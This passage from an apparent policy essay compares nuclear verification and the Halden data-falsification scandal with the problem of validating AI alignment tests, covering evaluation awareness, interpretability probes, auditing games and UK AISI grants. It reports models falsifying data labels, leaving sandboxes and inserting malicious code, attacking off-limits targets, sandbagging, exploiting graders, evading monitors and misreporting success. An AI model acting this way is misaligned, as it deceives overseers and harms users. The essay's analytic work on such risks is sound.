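In 1987 the American and Soviet governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The governments signed an agreement in Moscow the following May. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. Seismographs recorded both explosions, so researchers could compare the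 magnitudes with independent measurements of the yields. The results confirmed that the same yield produced a higher magnitude at the Soviet site.

The rock had not changed since 1974, so the new measurements also helped scientists assess earlier tests. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated the yields of 96 explosions in one part of the Semipalatinsk site from 1965 to 1988 by combining worldwide magnitudes with two other measures. Such work did not require secret Soviet records.

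The Senate unanimously approved the 1974 treaty on 25 September 1990, after the two governments had negotiated detailed rules for checking compliance. But van der Vink and Paine note that the Bush administration wanted to gain experience with the treaty for an indefinite period before considering stricter limits. The research had made it harder to accuse the Soviet Union of large violations, but it could not make an American government support a complete ban.

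### From trial exchanges to a permanent system

Other countries did not want to depend on the superpowers for information. SIPRI's *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969) presents a joint assessment by seismologists from ten countries, four of which had nuclear weapons. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group had no power to negotiate a ban or decide whether a country had cheated, so its members could cooperate while their governments disagreed about these questions.

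The group ran three large trials. In 1984, countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when waves arrived and how strong they were. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings. In the third trial, which began in 1995, they sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington. Svein Mykkeltveit of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, led the planning for this trial. When governments began to negotiate a complete ban in 1994, their experts had already spent 18 years working out which stations, data formats and procedures it would need.

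The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring facilities, half of them seismic stations. The others detect sound waves in the oceans and the air, or radioactive material. The member states all have access to the data and share the costs, with richer countries paying more. The system helps them identify explosions, but *Seismology and CTBT Verification* describes its role as "assisting" individual states with technical advice. Each government decides for itself whether another has broken the treaty, much as the NRC itself interprets the results of experiments it shares with industry.

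The treaty is still not in force, because several countries whose approval it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The monitoring system has operated anyway and recorded North Korea's nuclear tests. An international AI body could similarly begin with trial exchanges before governments agree on common rules.

### The Halden Reactor Project

The countries that shared the Halden reactor were mostly allies, and they wanted the same experiments. Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) ran the small research reactor in Halden and, from 1958, hosted a joint project there under what is now the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mainly rich countries. Norway paid a large share of the cost, and regulators, research institutes, power companies and fuel manufacturers from other countries paid the rest.

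The members agreed on a joint research programme, usually for three years at a time, through a board on which they were represented. Unlike HEI's sponsors, who cannot choose its studies, Halden's members helped to choose the joint experiments. All of them received the results, while outsiders had to rely on what the project later published. A company could also pay IFE for a separate test under a private contract and keep the results to itself.

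Halden's researchers put instruments inside fuel rods to measure temperature and pressure while the reactor was running. NEA's *Halden Reactor Project* notes that organisations used the data extensively to check computer codes that predict how fuel behaves in normal operation and when a reactor loses its cooling water. In a 2006 Halden test of heavily used fuel, the pellets broke into small pieces, and some escaped when the metal tube around them burst. Regulators now have to consider this when they decide how long companies may keep fuel in a reactor.

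The project also studied how people operate reactors. Researchers watched professional crews deal with accidents in a simulated control room. In one study, analysts used different methods to predict which tasks the crews would find difficult, and the researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did. No method was reliable in every case. This mattered to regulators, who use such methods to estimate how often human error might cause an accident. The NRC, which took part in the project, also drew on Halden's research for its guidance on control rooms.

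IFE's board decided in June 2018 to permanently close the reactor, which had operated for nearly 60 years. The NEA says the reasons were technical and financial, and NewsInEnglish.no reports that environmental groups welcomed the decision. IFE continued research that did not need the reactor, including the work on control rooms. But the members had shared one ageing reactor, so they all lost it when it closed. In 2021 the NEA started a new programme that spreads joint fuel experiments over several reactors.

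### Altered data at Halden

In 2019, while IFE was preparing to move old results into a new database, employees reported that colleagues had altered data in some private tests. Investigators examined eight projects for seven customers and found misconduct in five of the projects, affecting four customers. DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024), an inspection report by Norway's nuclear regulator, explains how it happened.

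IFE's software converted electrical signals from the instruments into temperatures and other measurements. In some projects, employees added a hidden step that changed the signals first, so the test appeared to meet the customer's specifications. A separate program sent data to the control room, so the operators still saw the correct values. In other projects, employees changed the equipment without telling the customer. In at least one case they kept two sets of drawings, one for the customer and one showing what they had built.

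An official at the Norwegian regulator sent the NRC details of one such case (Sneve, 2020). The test was meant to show what happens when water enters a cracked fuel rod, and the customer had agreed to valves within 50 millimetres of the fuel. After valves of this kind failed in an earlier test, IFE apparently used ordinary valves about 16 metres away. Water would reach the fuel quite differently from that distance, so the test no longer represented a real crack.

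IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* dates the misconduct to between 1995 and 2003. But DSA says that in one Canadian project, water flowed in the wrong direction from 1995 until 2016. DSA also links an equipment change to a 1997 leak that released radioactive iodine equal to 5.7% of the annual limit. Three of the four customers told IFE that the misconduct had not affected safety. The fourth had not answered when DSA finished its report in October 2024. Norwegian prosecutors dismissed complaints from both IFE and DSA, according to IFE's *Økokrim dismisses formal complaint*.

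DSA thinks the motive was money. IFE depended on large private contracts and wanted to avoid losing them or paying for delays and repairs. Some managers at the time knew about the misconduct or took part in it.

The investigators interviewed staff, read emails and checked only a sample of the joint experiments, and they found no misconduct. This is somewhat weaker than IFE's claim that the joint project had no irregularities. The investigators attributed the lack of misconduct to openness, since all the participating countries could see the results. That is plausible, because members who compared the data with their own calculations might have noticed something strange. But the private contracts also created stronger financial pressure, so openness may not be the whole explanation.

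To find a hidden step in the software, the members would have needed the original signals and the conversion program as well as the final results. For the same reason, a government that shares results from an AI evaluation should also share the model's full responses and the code that scored them.

### The IAEA's coordinated projects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, supports shared research much more cheaply. It chooses a question and invites perhaps 10 or 15 institutes from different countries to work on it for several years. Some receive a contract worth a few thousand euros a year, while others, mostly from richer countries, take part unpaid. The participants' own governments or employers cover most of the cost. The researchers meet regularly to compare work, and the IAEA usually publishes the results.

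In the 1990s the IAEA used this approach to compare computer codes for nuclear fuel. Participants from many countries received the details of several Halden experiments and had to predict the results before seeing the measurements, so they could not adjust their codes to fit the answers. The comparison also let laboratories that could not have afforded a test reactor find out how good their codes were.

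Such a project can be useful to rivals because they need to share only their software's predictions, not the software itself. But a few thousand euros will not pay for a new experiment. The IAEA could compare the fuel codes cheaply because Halden's members had already paid for the measurements. An institute may also drop out if its government loses interest.

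## What research on propensity tests and interpretability would have to show

Methods for judging AI alignment need a stated context of use, as do the tests the FDA qualifies for drug development. A propensity test might support the narrow claim that one version of a coding agent rarely oversteps its permissions in ordinary software work, at a company that logs what the agent does. The same result would only weakly support the broad claim that the model is aligned. A tool that reads a model's internal state could be reliable enough to choose which of a million transcripts a person should review, but far too unreliable to clear a model for release.

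A propensity test produces a failure rate, so a reviewer has to know how uncertain the rate is and whether it would hold outside the test. Claims from interpretability tools about what is going on inside a model are harder to check, because researchers know the right answer only for models they have deliberately given a flaw.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run of a test, and the runs are independent. The chance of a clean record in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean record one time in twenty, set

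(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That may not be very reassuring, since a model that failed at this rate and did a million tasks a day would fail about a thousand times a day. The reactor industry's 59 calculations follow the same rule, as 3/59 is about 5%.

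But test runs are often not independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs are really 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model always fails in 5% of the situations that matter. The chance that 30 randomly chosen scenarios include none of those situations is 0.95^30, or about 21%. For a failure like this, n is 30, and the bound is about 10%.

The grader can also miss failures. If it catches only 60% of them, 3,000 runs with no detected failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(0.6 × 3,000), or 1 in 600. Graders are now usually AI models, so a reviewer would need evidence of how often they miss failures.

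A test of the AI model GPT-6 Astra, which the US developer OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how to read such a bound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The failure rate with that prompt is therefore below about 1 in 6,700. At its earlier rate, Astra would have falsified labels in about 34 of the 20,000 runs, so the explanation clearly changed its behaviour. The bound applies only to prompts with the explanation, and most real users would not think to include one.

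### When deployment differs from the test

The UK AI Security Institute found an even larger effect of wording. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, much like the real incident with Mythos 5. Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some cases it invented identities and built trust with software developers to slip malicious code into their projects. When the institute changed the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly, Astra went outside the exercise in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The rate fell about thirtyfold, so a reviewer who saw only the second result would think Astra was much safer than the first result suggests.

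The relevant figure depends on how people will write their instructions, so a developer would have to show that its test prompts resemble real ones. Even a small mismatch can account for most failures. If 1% of real tasks are unlike anything in the test and the model fails in a fifth of those, it fails in 1 of every 500 tasks overall, even if it never fails in the rest.

OpenAI tried to reduce the mismatch by starting from real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue from there. Another AI model simulated the computer tools, so the two models couldn't damage anything real. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The numbers are large enough that the difference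 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

The monitor detected no actions by either model that formed part of a broader misaligned plan, the most serious category. If the monitor would have detected such actions, Astra's rate of them is below about 1 in 18,000 by the 3/n rule. This bound applies to a single final step in a coding task inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the simulation is more useful for judging internal risk than for predicting how outside customers' models will behave.

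### Do models recognise tests?

Researchers measure how well models recognise tests in several ways, and the results are hard to compare. One way is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of the same kind, reports that the best score in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acted as an agent. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models are apparently best at spotting tests of agents, which are the tests most relevant to dangerous behaviour.

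Other researchers count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, made them in 27.7% at the lower of these settings. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding work, Astra made them in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original conversations. This suggests that simulating real work makes a model much less likely to detect a test, though it still sometimes does. When OpenAI had another model compare simulated sessions with the originals, that model mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

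These counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *EvalDetectBench* notes that models without a chain of thought mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of it. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale.

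Anthropic also asks whether recognizing a test affected the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript of a model, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models.

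The trend continued in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that developers are falling behind on alignment. That follows only if recognising a test makes a model look better aligned than it is.

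### Does recognition change what they do?

Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies from the same year. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that a model's ability to recognise a test is separate from its abilities to act on that recognition and to control it, so a model may be good at one and poor at another. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that the test results are wrong.

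At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. People usually worry that models will behave better in tests than in real use, but all six behaved worse. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. In a further experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

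A small experiment on an Anthropic model appears to contradict this but may be consistent with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. But the added line also says that the test is about behaviour, and Fable 5.2 may have been reacting to that, as Hsu and Arnesen's result would predict. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used only one environment for this comparison, and calls the work very tentative.

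These studies suggest that models that recognize a test may behave better or worse than they otherwise would, depending on what they think the test is for. If so, a regulator can't treat every test result as a best case and demand a safety margin. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness shapes a choice but says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect, which a reviewer would need to know to correct a score.

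One partial remedy is to leave out the runs in which the model says it is being tested. OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this shrinks the sample. Leaving out half of 3,000 clean runs doubles the bound to 1 in 500, and the model may have recognised the test without saying so in some of the remaining runs. Apollo did not try to correct its results. It concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

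### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Interpretability might help by detecting when a model recognizes a test without saying so, or even by switching that recognition off. Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model organism, a language model they trained to add type hints to its Python code when it thought it was being tested and to leave them out in normal use. Type hints, which are notes on what kind of data each variable holds, are harmless. But the model followed the same pattern as one that behaves well only when watched, and the researchers knew exactly how it was supposed to behave in each case.

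When a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text up to that point. In a simplified example with only two numbers, test prompts produce (5, 2) on average, ordinary prompts produce (1, 2), and a new prompt produces (4, 2).

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled prompts. Here it would learn to ignore the second number and to classify a prompt as a "test" when the first number is above 3, so it would classify the new prompt as a test. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it, because activations contain a lot of information that never affects the answer.

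A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without the labels, to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. In the example, it might learn one pattern, (1, 0), that is active in text that sounds like an exam, and another, (0, 1), that is active in Python code. It would then represent the new prompt as four units of the first pattern and two of the second. Researchers interpret each pattern by reading the texts in which it is most active, so they may discover something they weren't looking for, but they may also give a pattern the wrong name.

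Activation steering changes a model's activations while it is running. Subtracting the difference between the two averages, (4, 0), from the new prompt's activations gives (0, 2), which is close to an ordinary prompt. The researchers can then watch what the model does. When Hua and colleagues did something similar in the real model, it wrote code without type hints during a test, as it did in normal use. Steering is better evidence than a probe that recognising a test affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the recognition and saw the behaviour change.

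The researchers could only tell that the steering had worked because they had decided in advance what the model would do in normal use. With an ordinary model, a reviewer who sees bad behaviour after steering can't be sure whether it reflects the model's real tendencies or damage from the steering. The UK AISI's research agenda, *Interpretability*, says that no method of this kind has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique.

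The agenda raises similar doubts about the other tools. A probe meant to detect lies may instead detect whether a statement is true, or what the model thinks the user believes. The patterns in a sparse autoencoder can have "holes", meaning they stay inactive for some examples of what they normally pick out. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off a lie detector, the model might become more honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

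Lies are also presumably rare, which limits what a reviewer can do with a detector. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 95% of the lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. In 100,000 answers, it flags 95 lies and 999 honest answers. The probe would save the reviewer a great deal of time in choosing which answers to read, but a single flag would not be enough reason to block a model.

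### Looking for planted flaws

Auditing games test these tools in more realistic conditions. One group gives a model a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known game. The flaw was a tendency to exploit errors made by the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about these errors, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit the others too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

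Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective using sparse autoencoders, well-chosen prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that a blind audit can work, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

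The UK institute's researchers and their partners ran a harder game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Testing the models with prompts failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Examining the models' internals was more promising, but the red team had trained in behaviours that could make those results misleading too.

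The most useful method in that game was a small amount of extra training. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some of the honest models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method is therefore a poor way to show that a model is sandbagging, but a regulator who only wants to know what the model can do could still rely on it.

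In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues made such games larger and cheaper by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. Their *AuditBench* contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. The investigator tried to identify them using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that produced many varied prompts for the model. Some tools that had worked well in isolation did not help the investigator.

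So far, interpretability has not shown a consistent advantage over good prompting at finding planted flaws. It could still matter more for a model that behaves well in every test anyone can think of, since prompting would reveal nothing. The sandbagging game came closest to that situation, and neither approach was reliable in it.

The planted flaws may also be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues found it easier to catch models that had learned the behaviour from made-up documents than models that had learned it from examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures interpretability tools by how much better an AI predictor does with them than without them. It warns that researchers plant these flaws with narrow extra training, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also find flaws that arise naturally.

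### The missing research

Researchers have not agreed on definitions. OpenAI's figure of 9.6% for evaluation awareness and Apollo's 50.6% both describe GPT-6 Astra, but on different tasks. Anthropic's 43% describes Claude Mythos 5.2 and counts only cases in which the awareness affected a choice. Nobody can use such figures to rank models. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised its section on evaluation awareness, re-explaining one term and removing a comparison chart that had caused confusion. Agreeing on what to count would cost little, and a safety institute could organise it. Defining an intention to deceive in a way that researchers could check a probe against needs a conceptual advance.

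Better model organisms would need both money and access. A realistic flaw probably has to develop during ordinary training, as a side effect of rewarding the wrong thing, and repeating that training many times is expensive. But developers already have models with natural flaws. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had to solve extremely hard hacking problems with an easier, off-limits target nearby. It mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. If OpenAI kept versions of Sol from different stages of training and let outsiders study them, the outsiders could test whether their tools would have found the problem early, when it was still rare. In the Hugging Face incident, earlier OpenAI models misbehaved severely while working on similar hacking problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues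 that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development.

Researchers also need to check predictions against what happens in deployment, and the main obstacle is access. An evaluator would write down the expected rate of some misbehaviour before release, then compare it with the rate in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows how the rate in real use could be measured. Zhang and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection and from Transluce's own work. About 2% contained severe cases of evading a monitor, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

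Sessions like these are enough to check a predicted rate of 2%, which would produce about 170 cases. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions, researchers would need a million sessions to expect ten cases, and only developers and their large customers have that many. Severe incidents are rarer still, so a regulator would probably have to measure milder misbehaviour instead and find out whether models that do more of it also cause severe incidents more often.

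Replication depends mostly on money, but also on access. peralice tried only one added line on Fable 5.2 because such measurements are expensive, and a modest grant would pay to repeat the experiment in 50 environments on models from several developers. Apollo wanted to compare Astra's awareness with Sol's, but it had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. Developers are starting to allow slightly more access. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December 2026 to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. They may read raw chains of thought, but OpenAI decides on any further access they ask for.

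The hardest thing to establish is whether a test will stay valid on the next model. More money would pay for more measurements on current models, but researchers lack a theory of which results will hold for later ones. AISI asks whether there might be "universal lying mechanisms", internal processes that any model would need in order to deceive someone. A detector for such a process should keep working as models improve, but nobody has shown that such a process exists. Researchers usually interpret a model's internal patterns by looking at the words that activate them, and this may also stop working if future models do much of their reasoning without words.

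### Can validation keep up?

One objection is that this research would arrive too late. Regulators took nine years from the first CiPA meeting to issue new guidance on heart rhythms, although the human heart did not change in that time. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart and updated some of its alignment tests in between. It has also dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models score too high for them to be useful. Findings about models can become outdated even faster. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are being tested.

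The best reply is that a regulator can validate a procedure for making tests instead of validating each test. The procedure might require an independent team to write new scenarios after a model's training has finished, so that the model cannot have been trained on them. The team would fix its grading rules, try the scenarios on several models with known flaws and several without, and then predict how often the new model will misbehave in its first month of use. At the end of the month, it would publish the prediction alongside the actual rate. Each new model would add to this record of predictions, even though the scenarios themselves would soon be out of date. Parts of this procedure exist already. After Astra's training was complete, OpenAI built two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. The CiPA study froze its method before the real test, which was also the strongest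 part of that study.

But the record would grow slowly. If the procedure made good predictions for five models in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. Good predictions for fifty models in a row would lower this to about 6%. No single developer releases that many models in a reasonable time, so several developers would have to use the same procedure. This is a practical argument for public funding and common standards.

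A good record would also provide little evidence about a model with a new ability that matters for the test. If the model could recognise the new scenarios and hide that it had, it might pass every step and still behave differently in use. A qualification for an alignment method should therefore lapse under stated conditions, such as a model becoming much better at telling tests from real use or at evading monitors. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than the model before it and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Under such a rule, a method qualified on GPT-6 Astra might already have needed checking again.

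## The UK AI Security Institute's alignment grants

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced 60 grants to outside researchers from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for alignment research that it runs with other governments, companies and charities. The institute planned a second round for that summer but later said one was unlikely in 2026. Meanwhile, its chief scientist and members of its alignment team founded a non-profit with several times as much money as the fund.

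### A testing body inside government

The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Burnham split up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). One department therefore both promotes AI and tests whether it is safe, which resembles the combination that failed at the AEC. The move did not create this problem, because the science department had also held both jobs. The danger is smaller than it was at the AEC because the Cabinet Office does not license AI models.

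The institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It negotiates with companies for access to their models, says it has "priority access" to the best ones, and has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

### Three grant schemes

The institute's first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects on how AI could disrupt financial markets, health care, energy grids and other systems that society depends on. For example, thousands of trading agents might each do what their owners want and still cause a crash by selling at the same moment. Testing one model's alignment would not reveal this risk.

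The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad, mostly for work on security problems such as misuse and attacks on AI systems. Applicants must argue that the research would not happen without the grant. The condition is sensible because public money has little effect if it pays for a study that a developer would have run anyway. But it is hard to enforce, since every applicant has a reason to say that nobody else would pay.

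Applicants to the Challenge Fund first send a short expression of interest. If the institute shortlists them, one of its researchers, called a research sponsor, helps them improve the full proposal before the institute decides whether to fund it. This should help with a problem the FDA had, that academics often did not know what evidence a regulator could use.

The institute normally pays grant recipients monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. It can therefore stop paying for a project that stalls. But a small non-profit may struggle to cover salaries while it waits, and a mathematician can't always predict what she will have proved by a given date.

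### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

The Alignment Project used much the same procedure for larger grants. It opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. Universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent teams could apply, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development." The fund was large by the standards of the time. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.

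Governments, companies and charities contributed to the grants. The public funders were the British, Canadian and Australian safety institutes, ARIA, and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main research funding body. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first companies to join, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Other supporters included the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences and several smaller charities and investors.

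The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a total of £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI. It gives no figure for any other funder, so readers can't use it to calculate how much research British taxpayers got for each pound they paid, whereas the GAO could make that calculation for the EPA and HEI.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications, with an average grant of around £450,000. It says it judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute allowed one week for the first stage of assessment. If it kept to that timetable, staff had to assess more than 100 applications a day, though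 these were only expressions of interest.

The shortlisted applicants then had four weeks with a research sponsor. If each application took one day a week of a sponsor's time, the shortlist would have taken 404 working days, or nearly two years of work for one person, before any project started. This makes Cavanaugh and Camilleri's worry about distracting the institute's technical staff easier to understand.

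Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. This gives some protection against sponsors favouring projects that they had helped to design.

### What the grants pay for

The fund's main purpose was to make AI systems safer, not to help outsiders judge how safe they are. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Researchers use the term AI control for work on stopping a system that may be trying to do harm. A good control method would help a developer, but a regulator would still need a way to check whether it works.

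The fund's research priorities also included benchmark design and evaluation, cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science and interpretability. The AI Security Institute wanted interpretability research partly to detect hidden properties such as deception.

*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says the AI Security Institute deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers were underrating. This is reasonable for a public funder, since others already fund the popular areas. But it may leave less money for repeating existing tests and checking whether they predict anything, which few people find exciting.

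The institute says the 60 projects come from fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but its announcement does not count them by subject. The announcement describes three projects, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. Two of the five would change how developers build or train models, one is about the rules and incentives around AI, one is a theory of how misalignment arises, and one concerns data on human preferences. None is mainly a propensity test or an interpretability tool. Five projects are too few to show what the other 55 are about, especially as the institute picked three of the five to illustrate the range.

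**Scientist AI** is a project of LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that aims to build a system that is safe by design. One part of the system tracks where its training text came from and how trustworthy each source is. This is meant to teach the model that people hold an opinion or behave manipulatively, without the model adopting the opinion or behaviour.

Another part splits the reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue its own goals. This should make it less likely to deceive anyone. An assessor could learn a lot from reading the exchange, but only if it included the reasoning that determined the answer, which a model's written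 reasoning can leave out.

**Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the programs that adjust a model's weights during training to reduce its errors. Many sets of weights may do about equally well, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will settle on. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which treats the size of the error as the height of a landscape and moves the weights through it like a ball rolling without friction. The ball keeps moving because it never loses energy, and under certain assumptions the researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape.

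Suppose two sets of weights make equally few errors, but a model with one of them deceives its users. If training would produce the deceptive model 10% of the time, a developer could in principle calculate this beforehand and change the training to make that outcome rarer. But the calculation only gives the probabilities of different weights, so someone still has to work out which weights lead to deception, and that requires the tests that researchers have not yet validated. The project will try the method at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions when misaligned ones are simpler.

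The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They are also studying what a system should remember. Rules designed for people do not take advantage of the fact that a model can be made to forget. A company can show a model a secret document and then make the model forget it, which it cannot do with an employee. An evaluator could offer a model the same temptation many times without the model remembering the earlier occasions.

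Benjamin Van Roy's theoretical project at Stanford may matter most for testing. He wants to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. This might supply part of the missing theory of which test results will hold for later models. John Duchi leads the other Stanford project, on what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences.

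The institute planned to make its decisions in November 2025, so even the earliest projects had been running for only about a year by December 2026. That is too short to judge a basic research fund by its findings.

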